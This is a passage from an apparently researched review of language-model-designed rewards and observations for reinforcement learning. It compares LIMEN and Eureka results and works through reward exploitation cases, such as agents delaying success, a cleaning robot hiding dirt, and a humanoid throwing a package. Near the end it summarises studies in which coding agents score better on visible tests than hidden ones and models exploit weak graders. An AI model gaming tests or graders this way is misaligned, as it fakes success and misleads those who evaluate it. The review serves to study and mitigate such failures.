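| Go1 | 48% | 7%? | 44%? | 7% |

A question mark means the paper's text is unclear about which method a number belongs to, so the match is the most likely one based on the learning curves. The text and the curves also differ by a few points in places.

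The joint search scored at least 45 per cent on every task, whereas each narrower search fell to 1 per cent or less on at least one. That supports the paper's main claim. Jaswal and colleagues also write that joint search consistently performs better, but the table contradicts this. Joint search won clearly only on the hard grid. It roughly tied with a narrower search on the easy and medium grids, led by only four points on the Go1, and lost by 25 points on the arm.

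If an engineer ran both narrower searches on every task and kept the better result, the average success rate would be 69 per cent, against 75 per cent for joint search. This would take twice the computing power, but the comparison suggests that much of joint search's advantage comes from not having to know beforehand whether the rewards or the observations are the problem.

### Why joint search lost on the arm

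A joint search can leave the observations unchanged, so the best interface it can reach is at least as good as the best one a reward-only search can reach. On the arm, the joint search failed to find its best interface.

The reward it did find looks sensible. With d as the distance from hand to target in metres, its main part is

0.6 exp(−½(d/0.02)²) + 0.3 exp(−½(d/0.05)²) + 0.1 exp(−½(d/0.15)²)

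This term is 1 on target, 0.74 at two centimetres, 0.30 at five and 0.12 at ten. The widest of the three curves gives some reward for approaching from a distance, and the narrowest rewards precision around the two-centimetre threshold. The other terms are a small bonus for moving with the target and small penalties for large or abrupt commands.

Jaswal and colleagues blame the observations. The mapping has 94 features, including the target's acceleration, the rate at which that acceleration changes, and predicted tracking errors up to 1.6 seconds ahead. The arm's policy network has only 32 units per layer, compared with 512 in the first layer of the Go1's network, so the extra inputs may have made learning especially difficult for the arm. The language model also wrote 174 features for the easy grid task, where far fewer would do. Jaswal and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the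 number of features from the success score. A simpler check would be to train the arm with the joint search's reward and the raw observations, but they do not report doing this.

### Scores during the search and after it

The success rates that LIMEN uses to choose an interface are less reliable than those from retraining. For the joint search, they compare as follows:

| Task | Best score during the search (3 runs) | Retrained (10 runs) |
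|---|---|---|
| Easy grid | 99% | 99% |
| Medium grid | 97% | 99% |
| Hard grid | 76% | 85% |
| Panda arm | 67% | 45% |
| Go1 | 55% | 48% |

On the grids, the policies were retrained for more steps, which probably explains why two of them improved. The robot policies trained for the same number of steps both times, so the arm's fall of 22 points and the Go1's fall of seven probably come from selecting interfaces whose scores were high by chance, a problem that reward search has too. If 30 interfaces all had a true success rate of 45 per cent, and their three-run averages varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would score about 65 per cent on average.

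In a later experiment, Jaswal and colleagues trained five more policies on each robot interface, and the arm succeeded 54 per cent of the time. Pooling these with the ten earlier runs gives a success rate of 48 per cent, far below the 70 per cent from the reward-only search. That search had scored 71 per cent before retraining, so selection had barely inflated its score.

To see whether revising earlier candidates helps, Jaswal and colleagues also had the language model write 30 interfaces independently for each of four tasks. Average success was 2.1 per cent on the medium grid, 0.8 on the hard grid, 21.5 on the Go1 and 10.9 on the arm. They compare these averages with LIMEN's best interfaces, which favours LIMEN because a best score is always above an average. The best of the 30 also fell far short of LIMEN's best on every task, and this comparison is fair because both are the highest of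 about 30 scores from three runs each. Revising earlier candidates therefore helps here, as it did for Eureka.

### Repeating the search

Testing how reliably the search finds a good interface requires repeating the search, because ten training runs show only how reliably a given interface trains policies. Jaswal and colleagues ran the search five times on each grid task. All five searches worked on the easy grid (97 to 100 per cent) and the medium grid (87 to 100 per cent). On the hard grid, two reached 76 and 69 per cent, and the other three stayed below 10 per cent.

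The main results come from the best of five joint searches, which reached 76 per cent, while the average over all five is at most 35 per cent. This weakens the one clear win for joint search, because observation-only search reached 33 per cent in a single search, and three of the five joint searches did worse than that. With two successes in five, the true share of joint searches that succeed could also be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent.

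Jaswal and colleagues did not repeat the searches on the robots, so the arm's result may be partly bad luck. For the same reason, the Go1's four-point lead is almost no evidence of which method is better.

### Are some kinds of task limited by observations?

From these results, Jaswal and colleagues conclude that the grid tasks are mainly limited by observations, while robot control is frequently limited by the reward. However, the defaults differed between the two groups of tasks. By default, a grid agent receives a seven-by-seven patch around itself, which covers at most 60 per cent of the smaller grid and 29 per cent of the larger one. LIMEN's observation programs read the whole grid and can report the pyramid's position even when it is outside the patch. The reward-only search on the grids therefore lacked information that no reward could supply.

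The robots' default observations were much more useful. They came directly from the simulator's variables, and the training code rescaled them automatically, so an observation program had less to improve. With a poorer default, the arm might have looked limited by its observations too. In Park and colleagues' removal experiment, the simulated humanoid kept most of its score without a shaped reward but scored nothing with raw observations, so robot control isn't always limited by the reward.

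The grid programs also do part of the task. On the medium grid, the program finds the nearest free cell next to the green square and gives the agent that cell's position. On the hard grid, it gives the direction to the pyramid until the agent holds the ball, and then the direction to the hexagon. This is similar to giving a policy the state of a reward machine. The policy still has to get around walls and between rooms, but the program chooses where it should go. The prompt tells the language model to help the network learn and not to solve the task, but the success score doesn't enforce this.

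### The interface for the Go1

For the Go1, LIMEN found a mapping with 98 features and a reward with 14 terms. Many of the features match those in Anymal's hand-written code. The rest are more specific to recovering from a push. In shortened form, three of them are

`pos_coarse = pos_xy / 1.0`

`pos_fine = clip(pos_xy / 0.1, -5, 5)`

`future_pos = pos_xy + 0.2 * velocity_xy`

The first two inputs give the robot's displacement at different scales. Two centimetres from the start, the coarse value is only 0.02 but the fine value is 0.2, which is easier for a network to react to. At 80 centimetres, the fine value has reached its limit of 5, but the coarse value of 0.8 still shows the distance. The third input is the robot's predicted position a fifth of a second ahead.

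The main reward terms are for staying upright and staying close to the starting point. With d as the distance from the start in metres, the position term is

4 × (0.3e^(−d) + 0.4e^(−5d) + 0.3e^(−20d))

One reward term gives 4 when the robot is at the start, 2.2 when it is ten centimetres away and 0.9 when it is half a metre away. Another term rewards the robot for moving towards the start when it is far away, and fades as the robot gets close. A fall subtracts 20 from the reward.

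An early version scaled the position reward by how upright the robot was, so a robot that had not yet learned to stand got no reward for returning. A later version removed this condition, and success during the search rose from 32 to 55 per cent. Jaswal and colleagues present this as a case of evolution changing a reward's structure. But the later version also introduced both displacement at two scales and coordinates in the robot's own frame, so the reward change may explain only part of the improvement.

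The LIMEN paper also reports that the method repeatedly discovered potential-based shaping. The published rewards contain terms for getting closer to a goal, but these leave out the discount factor, and the Go1's version caps the reward for each step. The rewards also include bonuses that aren't potential-based, such as one for facing the pyramid on the easy grid. The invariance theorem therefore doesn't cover these rewards.

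The Go1's mapping could not run on a physical robot as it stands, because the robot has no sensors for two of its inputs, the exact force of the current push and the exact distance from the starting point. The arm's mapping also uses the frequencies and phases of the target's path to calculate where the target will go. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on privileged information.

### Changed conditions and cost

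Jaswal and colleagues also tested whether the two robot interfaces still worked when the task became harder. They kept the observation mapping and reward but trained new policies from scratch, five for each condition:

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Go1, original task | 50.3% |
| Go1, pushes twice as strong | 17.8% |
| Go1, more frequent pushes | 10.3% |
| Arm, original task | 53.9% |
| Arm, target 1.5 times as fast | 45.1% |
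| Arm, larger target path | 29.9% |

They take the gradual decline as a sign that the interfaces capture something about the task beyond the original settings. That may be true, but the numbers have no baseline. A push of 800 newtons might knock the Go1 more than ten centimetres out of position however well it recovers. Training policies on the reward-only interface under the same conditions, or running a new search, would show how much of the decline comes from the interface.

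The searches took little computing time or money. On one NVIDIA L4 graphics card, the five joint searches took 11.4 hours and cost $17.50 in language-model fees, and the ten narrower ones took 24.7 hours and cost $24.60. These totals leave out the repeated searches, the independent samples and the retraining. The paper's text gives six to seven hours for a robot search, but its cost table lists 3.6 hours for the arm and 5.6 for the Go1.

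### Was LIMEN the first?

In the LIMEN paper, Jaswal and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously searched for observation and reward programs together to build an interface from raw simulator state. Several earlier systems did something similar. In 2024, two years before the LIMEN paper, Park and colleagues had Eureka write both programs for Anymal, work that the paper doesn't cite. The same year, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write features and an additional reward in one feedback loop. The LIMEN paper cites their work among methods that learn neural representations, although the features are Python code. In LERO, Wei and colleagues evolved both observations and rewards for teams of agents, and ran each part separately for comparison.

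The same group's *Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also writes the action mapping and chooses the learning algorithm, network and training settings. The group tested it on simulated walking robots, among other tasks. With one algorithm, a four-legged robot's score rose from 4,823 to 5,981. A humanoid's rose from 548 to 5,426, but the group attributes the low starting score to unsuitable default settings. Because the system changes the training settings as well as the interface, these gains don't show what the interface contributed.

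Most of these systems improve an environment that already has working observations and rewards, whereas LIMEN starts with only the simulator's variables and a success measure. If its claim to be first is read that narrowly, it is defensible against all of them except perhaps Park and colleagues. LIMEN's more secure contribution is making joint search work on several tasks, with the narrower searches run alongside it.

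### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

The most important difference between the studies is what their narrower searches started with. When Eureka designed only Anymal's reward, the robot kept its human-designed observations, whereas the policy in LIMEN's reward-only search had the default observations. Park and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model can replace one part of a finished design, while Jaswal and colleagues tested whether improving one part is enough when nobody has designed the other.

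The drop from 0.986 to 0.196 on Anymal thus reflects both the difficulty of searching for a reward and observations at once and the loss of good human-designed observations. To separate the two effects, Park and colleagues would have needed to run a reward-only search with raw observations. That search might have scored below 0.196, in which case joint search would have been the better choice on Anymal too.

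The studies also differ in almost everything else:

| | Park and colleagues | Jaswal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Candidates | 80, in rounds of 16 | 30, one at a time |
| What the search revises | The best of the last round | Various designs from an archive |
| Tasks | One, a standard benchmark | Five new ones |
| Score | Closeness to the command | Share of successful episodes |
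| Human design for comparison | Yes | No |

Any of the first three differences could explain why joint search did better in 2026. The language model is a strong candidate, since GPT-4 could not produce working code for three parts at once. But joint search was still unreliable with the newer model on the hard grid and the arm. Both studies are therefore consistent with the view that a good joint design helps more than a good single part but is harder to find.

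A direct test would run both search methods on Anymal and LIMEN's five tasks, with the same language model and number of training steps. Each narrower search would run twice, once with a human design for the other part and once with a raw one. On the grids, the raw observations would have to include the whole grid. The test should also include a staged search, which tries each part alone, keeps the one that helps more and then designs the other. The staged search might work, because in LIMEN's results one part alone raised success on every task where the defaults failed. That part was the observations on the medium and hard grids, and the reward on the arm and probably the Go1.

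Repeating the searches would matter more than training extra policies on each result. Ten searches of each kind (joint, staged, reward-only and observation-only), followed by retraining, would show whether a gap like the 25 points on the arm comes from the method or from luck. Based on LIMEN's run times and fees, running these searches on its two robot tasks would take about 17 days on one graphics card and $280 in language-model fees, not counting retraining. If staged search did as well as joint search, the local optima that Park and colleagues found would matter less in practice than they feared. If Eureka with a newer model succeeded on both parts of Anymal, that would suggest the 2024 failure was due more to GPT-4 than to joint search.

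## How shaped rewards come to pay for the wrong behaviour

A good interface helps a policy reach a high return, but a high return doesn't guarantee that the robot does what its designer wanted. *Reward exploitation*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. It happens because training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which for the simulated bicycle was riding in circles.

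Sometimes the flaw is in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from gaps in the environment, such as a simulator bug that lets an agent skip the challenge. An engineer fixes a flawed reward by changing what earns reward, and fixes a gap by repairing the simulator or adding a previously unstated constraint.

### A wrong objective or a harmful shaping term

When a robot learns the wrong behaviour, the cause may be the task's own reward or the shaping. An engineer can tell which by working out what the best policy would be without the shaping. The robot that hovered near a button received a bonus for staying close. Without that bonus, its best policy would be to press the button, so the shaping was at fault.

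*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a constructed example in which the objective itself is wrong. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells. It can carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or hide it under a rug. Its reward rises by 1 for each cell that a sensor no longer registers as dirty, so hiding dirt earns as much as picking it up and takes less work. A potential based on distance guides the robot to the dirt. The trained robot hid dirt under the rug twice and delivered none to the bin.

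Removing the shaping would not help, because the rug would still earn just as much, and the invariance theorem doesn't correct a wrong objective.

When a language model generates a reward, it usually writes the task reward and the shaping as one function, which makes them harder to tell apart. The engineer first has to decide which term represents the task.

### Bonuses a robot can collect repeatedly

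A bonus is risky if a robot can collect it repeatedly without getting closer to finishing the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* gives an example from a grid world in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward that included 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in only about 5 per cent of episodes.

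The discount was 0.99, so walking forward forever would earn a discounted return of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. An agent that walks in circles earns less than 2 because it also has to turn, but it can start collecting reward immediately, without finding the key.

Rewards for events can have the same flaw. In LIMEN's task of placing a pyramid next to a square, the reward gives 2 for picking up the pyramid and subtracts 1.5 for putting it down in the wrong place, according to the shortened code that Jaswal and colleagues published. An agent holding the pyramid could drop it and pick it up again for a discounted gain of 0.99 × 2 − 1.5, or 0.48, every two steps. The reward for their hardest grid task avoids this problem by giving 5 for a pickup and subtracting 5 for a wrong placement, so discounting makes each repetition a small net loss.

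### Putting off success

If completing a task ends the episode, it also ends any bonus the robot was receiving at every step. Suppose the robot could complete the task now for a reward of R, or wait one step and collect a bonus of b first. Waiting reduces the value of R by (1 − γ)R, so it pays whenever

b > (1 − γ)R

With a discount of 0.99 and a completion reward of 10, this is true of any bonus above 0.1.

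LIMEN's reward for its easiest task is well above this limit. The agent has 80 steps to pick up a blue pyramid, and its reward has five terms:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picking up the pyramid | 10 |
| Facing the pyramid, at every step | 1 |
| Getting one cell closer (or further away) | 0.5 (or −0.5) |
| Arriving next to the pyramid | 0.5 |
| Every step | −0.005 |

Suppose the agent is facing the pyramid from the next cell, with 70 steps left. Picking it up at once is worth 10. If the agent instead faces it for 69 steps, it collects

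1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 50

It can then pick up the pyramid on the last step, which adds 10 × 0.99⁶⁹, or about 5. Waiting is therefore worth about 55, more than five times as much as acting at once. The penalty for each step lowers the total by only about 0.25. Never picking up the pyramid would be worth about 50.5, so the best policy completes the task as late as possible. This policy would count as fully successful, because the task only requires a pickup within 80 steps.

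Jaswal and colleagues write that these terms make the task easier while "preserving the correct optimal policy". The calculation shows that this holds only if the designer doesn't care about the order of events. Their prompt also told the language model to avoid reward hacking, but this evidently did not prevent a term of this kind.

The calculation relies on the shortened code and assumes that the pickup ends the episode. If it doesn't, the agent could collect far more by repeatedly dropping the pyramid and picking it up for 10 each time. The calculation also describes the best policy, which training may not find. The trained policies succeeded 99 per cent of the time, and Jaswal and colleagues report no waiting. One possible reason is that early in training, an agent that waits often turns away by accident, so taking 10 immediately is better than trying for a long series of 1s. The success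 rate doesn't show whether any agent learned to wait, but episode lengths could.

The rewards for the two harder grids include a similar bonus of 0.5 for every step in which the agent holds the object and faces a valid place to put it down. Placing the object correctly earns 13 on the medium grid and 20 on the hard one, so the agent gets more reward by waiting if the bonus exceeds 0.13 and 0.2 respectively, which it does on both grids.

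### Terms that merely accompany success

A reward term can look sensible because it rises whenever a robot succeeds, even though raising it doesn't complete the task. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of simulated robot hands that have to open a pair of scissors. A language model included a reward for the scissors being open, and the hands learned to collect it by holding the scissors slightly open without finishing the task.

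In another task, two hands had to lift a pot, and the language model wrote a reward for the pot's upward speed. The speed changed abruptly when the hands touched the pot, which made the reward too noisy for the policy to learn from.

Such terms can't be identified from training records alone, which is a weakness of the weights in MLREF. A better test is to change a term's weight, retrain and see whether success changes.

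Yang and colleagues ran this test on a large scale. They took reward terms that Eureka and a similar system had written for 14 tasks with robot hands, and trained a policy on each of many random combinations of weights. A model built for causal analysis then estimated which terms affected success. For a task in which one hand throws a ball and the other catches it, the model's first estimates wrongly included the ball's velocity as a cause of success and missed the penalty for hard impacts.

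A second stage checked the estimates against step-by-step recordings and corrected both errors. It let the strength of each link vary with the situation, since some effects occur only at the moment of contact. The final list of links goes into the prompt for a new task, and the language model sets the weight of any spurious term to zero.

The method needed no rounds of revision on six tasks outside the original 14. Its success rate reached 92 per cent on a catching task and 87 per cent on lifting the pot, better than Eureka after four rounds. A language model without the list of links had almost no success at lifting the pot.

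Yang and colleagues call these results "zero-shot", which can obscure how much training and generation the method requires. It needs many training runs on the original tasks, and the language model still writes 16 candidate rewards for each new one. The six new tasks also used the same kind of hand as the original 14, so many of the same reward terms were relevant.

In the pyramid reward, the bonus for facing the pyramid is harmful because the agent can collect it indefinitely. Removing spurious terms would not fix this. The agent has to face the pyramid to pick it up, so the bonus has a causal link to success.

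### Terms with the wrong weight

A reward can contain all the right terms and still favour the wrong behaviour if one of them is weighted too heavily. Suppose a walking robot's reward at each step is its speed v minus an energy penalty of c × v². This reward is highest at a speed of 1/(2c), so with c = 0.25 the best speed is two metres per second. If c is 500 times too large, the best speed is four millimetres per second.

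Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, collected realistic examples of such mistakes. They gave twelve graduate students a short time to write rewards for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. The students could train policies, watch videos of the results and revise their code. Even so, two of the final rewards had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the arm received more reward for moving away from the cabinet. Others had the same terms as the benchmark's reward but different weights. One student gave the penalty for large actions a weight of 1 instead of 7.5.

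Policies trained with PPO on the twelve rewards had an average score of 0.44, where 1 is the score with the benchmark's reward. (The average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.)

### Finding faults in generated rewards

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Youting Wang and four colleagues treat these problems as bugs. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function, and PPO trains an agent on it for a few hundred episodes. If the average reward is then above 0.5 but the success rate is below 0.2, a program warns that the agent may be exploiting the reward. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. Haiku can revise the function up to three times before full training begins.

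The team tested this on nine grid tasks and four simulated robot tasks, mostly with ten runs each. Two types of fault recurred. In some cases, small rewards at every step outweighed the reward for completing the task, which the team calls reward flooding. In others, the code misread the simulator, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. A few rewards were too small to guide the agent.

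One of the flooded rewards was for the key-and-door task on an eight-by-eight grid. It gave 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, but also 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key forever would therefore be worth 1, as much as reaching the goal can give. After a short training run, the agent succeeded 29 per cent of the time. Haiku removed the bonus for holding the key and made further changes. With the final version, the agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time after full training.

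The table shows average success on six of the grid tasks:

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, small grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Key and door, larger grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door, pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
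| Find the goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision raised success considerably on the second and third tasks. On the last two, even after revision, the generated rewards did worse than no shaping.

Much of the improvement from revision seems to come from a fixed, general list of mistakes to avoid, so the gains don't show that the diagnosis was responsible. The prompt for revisions included this list, but Haiku did not have it for its first attempt. With the list and the scores but no warnings, success was 88 per cent on the larger key-and-door grid and 71 per cent in the corridor. With the scores alone, it was 69 per cent on the grid and 12 per cent in the corridor.

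In a stricter comparison, the team gave the first attempt the same list and a full description of the simulator. They ran it on the same two tasks with Haiku, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revision changed average success by between −6 and +16 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The better prompt also prevented the earlier errors in reading the simulator.

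The team then compared diagnosis with a small search that used the same number of model calls and training episodes. This search wrote two rewards, revised the better one twice using only its scores, and kept the best of the four. With Haiku, the search reached 98 per cent on the key-and-door grid and 62 per cent in the corridor, while diagnosis reached 95 and 47 per cent. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to prefer diagnosis to an ordinary reward search.

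The exploitation warning was unreliable. In a test with three runs per condition, success in the corridor rose from 71 to 100 per cent when the team switched the warning off. Two running and hopping tasks had no success criterion, so the program always recorded their success rate as zero. Any high reward then triggered the warning, and Haiku responded by removing terms that had been helping.

### Whether stronger learners exploit more

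A more capable learner can find better ways of doing a task, but also better ways of exploiting a flawed reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of which effect is stronger. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated problems: directing traffic, responding to an epidemic, controlling a patient's blood glucose and playing an Atari flying game. They paired each flawed reward with a true reward that the learner never received. They trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

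With five of the nine rewards, larger networks scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the networks reached a certain size.

One of the sudden drops occurred in a traffic simulation where cars had to merge onto a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Cars controlled by small networks merged, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If another car merges, all 21 will travel at 25. If it stops instead, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, so stopping gets a higher reward even though the car never finishes its journey.

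Pan and colleagues also sorted the rewards by type of flaw. Four had the right terms with the wrong weights, and only one of these got worse with larger networks. The other five measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right one in only part of the environment, and four of these got worse. The sample is small, but it suggests that measuring the wrong thing is a more serious mistake than choosing the wrong weights. In most cases the flawed reward correlated strongly with the true one, but this did not prevent exploitation.

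Two newer studies of language models found more mixed results. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same requirements. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models trained with a weak grader also scored higher with a panel of stronger graders. But the share of the weak grader's newly awarded credit that the panel rejected grew at about the same rate for all three model sizes.

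So greater capability doesn't always make the true result worse, but it hasn't eliminated exploitation either. Pan and colleagues' older study may be more relevant to robots, because a robot policy trained from scratch learns only from its reward, as their networks did. A language model, by contrast, has learned a great deal about what people usually want before this kind of training starts, and can often infer the purpose of a test.

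### Repairing the form of a reward

The simplest way to fix the pyramid reward is to increase the pickup reward, R. The robot gains by waiting if the bonus b is greater than (1 − γ)R, so with γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 1, R must be above 100. ARCHIE's formula would set R to at least 800, so each step of waiting would lose at least 8 to discounting and gain only 1. However, the robot would also get a larger reward whenever the success test wrongly reported a pickup.

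An engineer can also change the form of the bonus. The next table shows what the agent could earn from the moment it faces the pyramid with 70 steps left, ignoring the small penalty for each step:

| Form of the facing bonus | Pick up at once | Wait, then pick up | Turn away and back until the end, then pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every step | 10 | 55 | 30 |
| 1 each time the agent turns to face the pyramid | 10 | 5 | 30 |
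| 1 for the first time only | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A potential of 1 while facing it | 9 | 4 | 4 |

With either of the last two forms, picking up the pyramid at once is best.

A reward function must record which milestones the agent has reached in order to reward each one only once. The functions in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* keep this record until the episode ends. LIMEN's functions receive only the old state, the action and the new state. Its bonus for arriving next to the pyramid therefore has the form in the second row, and the agent can earn it again by stepping away and returning.

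A true milestone can still change which policy is best. Suppose the corridor robot, three cells from its goal, could earn a one-time bonus of 0.5 by first stepping one cell in the wrong direction. With a discount of 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 0.81, while the detour is worth 0.5 + 0.9⁴, or about 1.16. The best policy therefore takes the detour and reaches the goal in five steps instead of three. The harm is limited because the robot can't keep collecting the bonus.

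**Potentials.** Potential-based shaping also removes the detour, but it may not help the robot learn. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of using hand-written shaping on 29 simulated robot tasks. Policies trained with the potential-based form did no better than those trained with the task reward alone. On the students' twelve cabinet rewards, the potential-based versions scored 0, while PPO scored 0.44 using the rewards directly.

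This was a hard test for potentials because Lee and colleagues used each step's shaping reward as the potential, even though some of its terms, such as the penalty for large actions, are poor measures of how promising a state is. A potential designed for the task might have done better. Still, the result agrees with Schubert and colleagues' box-pushing experiment.

A gated reward term applies only under certain conditions. In LIMEN's reward for placing the pyramid next to a square, for example, the agent receives reward for approaching the pyramid only while its hands are empty, and for approaching the square only while it holds the pyramid.

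*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) sets a stricter condition on the shaped reward for language models that solve reasoning problems. The method adds a bonus for varied solutions, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. During training, though, variety is much easier to achieve than correctness, so a model might learn to vary its solutions instead of solving the problem. The method therefore caps the bonus and gives it only to correct solutions.

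However, a bonus for correct solutions gives no guidance until the learner finds one. A robot arm that has never completed its task would therefore face the sparse-reward problem again. Even a less strict condition on the reward can hinder learning, as the uprightness requirement in LIMEN's early reward for the Go1 may have done.

### Keeping the shaping subordinate

A different approach leaves the shaping as it is and limits its influence during training. Lee and colleagues' method, HEPO, trains two policies side by side. One, π_H, learns only from the shaping. The other, π, learns from both the task reward and the shaping, under the condition that it does at least as well on the task:

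maximize J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

Here J is the expected return from the task reward and H is the expected return from the shaping. To apply the condition, HEPO gives π a reward of

(1 + α) × task reward + shaping reward

at each step. The weight α rises while π does worse on the task than π_H, and falls while it does better. For example, if π succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts and π_H in 50 per cent, the task reward becomes more important to π. Each policy collects half of the training data and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more simulated experience than ordinary PPO.

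With the students' cabinet rewards, HEPO scored 0.94, about twice PPO's score on the same rewards and nearly matching PPO's score on the benchmark's own reward. On the 29 tasks with expert-written shaping, it had a 62 per cent chance of beating a policy trained on the shaping alone, a modest but statistically significant advantage. HEPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

Its condition is also easy to meet if π_H does the task poorly. Suppose π_H, the policy trained on the shaping, has learned to wait in front of the pyramid until the last step. A second policy that waits just as long does equally well on the task, so it meets the condition and still collects the bonus.

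An earlier method, EIPO, instead requires the policy to do at least as well as one trained on the task reward alone. If the task-only policy picks up the pyramid promptly, this requirement rules out waiting. On a difficult task, however, the task-only policy may never succeed, and then almost any policy meets the requirement. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, EIPO did better than the task reward alone but not better than the shaping alone.

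A constraint can also target particular exploits, which may help when the objective is wrong. Osei retrained the cleaning robot with a penalty of 2 for each time it hid dirt and for any dirt it was still carrying when time ran out. The net reward for hiding dirt fell from 1 to −1. The new policy never used the rug and delivered two of the four units of dirt to the bin.

The retrained robot still exploited the sensor to some extent. It ended the episode with a third unit in its possession that had earned sensor reward, which counts as gaming under Osei's own definition. Other changes may also have contributed to the improvement, since the retrained robot practised for 800 episodes instead of 500 and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. Osei trained on one fixed layout and reports one final attempt for each version.

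The cleaning task does allow an exact guarantee. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor is either in the bin, under the rug or still with the robot, so

sensor reward = units delivered + exploits

If a program limited the robot to K exploits of the sensor, the robot would deliver at least as many units as the sensor reward minus K. With a sensor reward of 3 and a limit of one exploit, for example, the robot must have delivered at least two units. Osei proves this but did not train a robot with such a limit. The proof also depends on a complete list of exploits, which Osei had because the grid was designed to contain exactly two.

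## Whether a success measure is enough to catch a bad reward

Osei's guarantee for the cleaning robot required a complete list of exploits. Reward search can reject bad rewards without such a list, because it evaluates each reward by how well the resulting policy scores on the success measure. If a reward leads the simulated bicycle to ride in circles, the bicycle never arrives, so its policy scores zero and the search drops the reward.

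But the search compares policies only on what the measure records, so it favours an unwanted behaviour that the measure misses when that behaviour is easier to learn. Suppose a robot has to push a fragile box to a mark on the floor, and the measure records only whether the box gets there. A policy trained with one reward pushes the box carefully and succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts, while a policy trained with another throws the box and succeeds in 90 per cent. The search keeps the second reward and bases its next candidates on it.

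### The humanoid and the package

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case of this kind. A simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. In shortened form, the success test was

`success = norm(package_xy - target_xy) < 0.1`

The test uses only the package's horizontal position, and the episode ends as soon as the package is within ten centimetres of the target. A package that flies over the target would therefore pass the test. Eureka's search produced a reward that led the humanoid to throw the package.

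Lee and colleagues built Reward Design Agent (RDA) to catch such behaviour. GPT-5 receives the instruction, an image of the scene and the simulator code, and splits the instruction into subtasks (seven for the package). It writes eight reward functions, each with terms for the subtasks and a large bonus for success. RDA trains a policy on each function and records three attempts per policy. GPT-5 looks at frames from each attempt and the values of the reward terms, scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and describes what the robot did.

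RDA keeps the reward with the highest average subtask score instead of selecting by the success measure. GPT-5 then rewords a subtask if necessary and revises the reward code. The search runs for five rounds.

In one attempt at the package task, the robot crouched and pushed the box with its torso. GPT-5 gave the subtasks an average score of 0.64. It concluded that the reward for moving the box had outweighed the reward for hand contact, and changed the subtask to require both palms on the box throughout. It also changed the code:

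`forward = forward_raw * min(left_contact, right_contact)`

If the left hand's contact score is 0.6 and the right hand's is 0.1, the robot now gets only a tenth of the reward for moving the box forward. However, the contact scores measure how near each hand is to the middle of the box's rear face, not whether it touches the box. A robot could still push with its torso while holding both hands close to the surface, and a later video review would have to catch that.

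RDA's policies reached full success on this task within the first two rounds, but their alignment score, a rating of how well the behaviour matches the instruction, was only 0.30 at that point. A search that stopped at full success would have kept a policy that made the robot lean on the box. Further revisions raised the alignment score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark's human-written reward.

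In the torso-pushing attempt, the box stopped near the target and stayed there for almost 200 steps, until time ran out, without counting as a success. In its video review, GPT-5 attributed this to inaccurate placement, but the reward may also have favoured waiting. The starting reward that Lee and colleagues published gives 8 for success, with a discount of 0.98. By the same rule as for the pyramid, waiting yields more than succeeding if the robot can collect more than 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 per step. Two terms, for having the box close to the target and for stopping it there, together give about 0.19 per step for a box just outside the ten-centimetre limit. The robot may have trained on a slightly different version of this reward, so the cause is uncertain. The success measure catches this fault, because a robot that waits forever scores zero.

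### Success and alignment on 16 tasks

To measure alignment, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare five videos of each policy with the instruction and rate each video four times on a scale from 1 to 5. Across three training runs, this gave 60 ratings per task.

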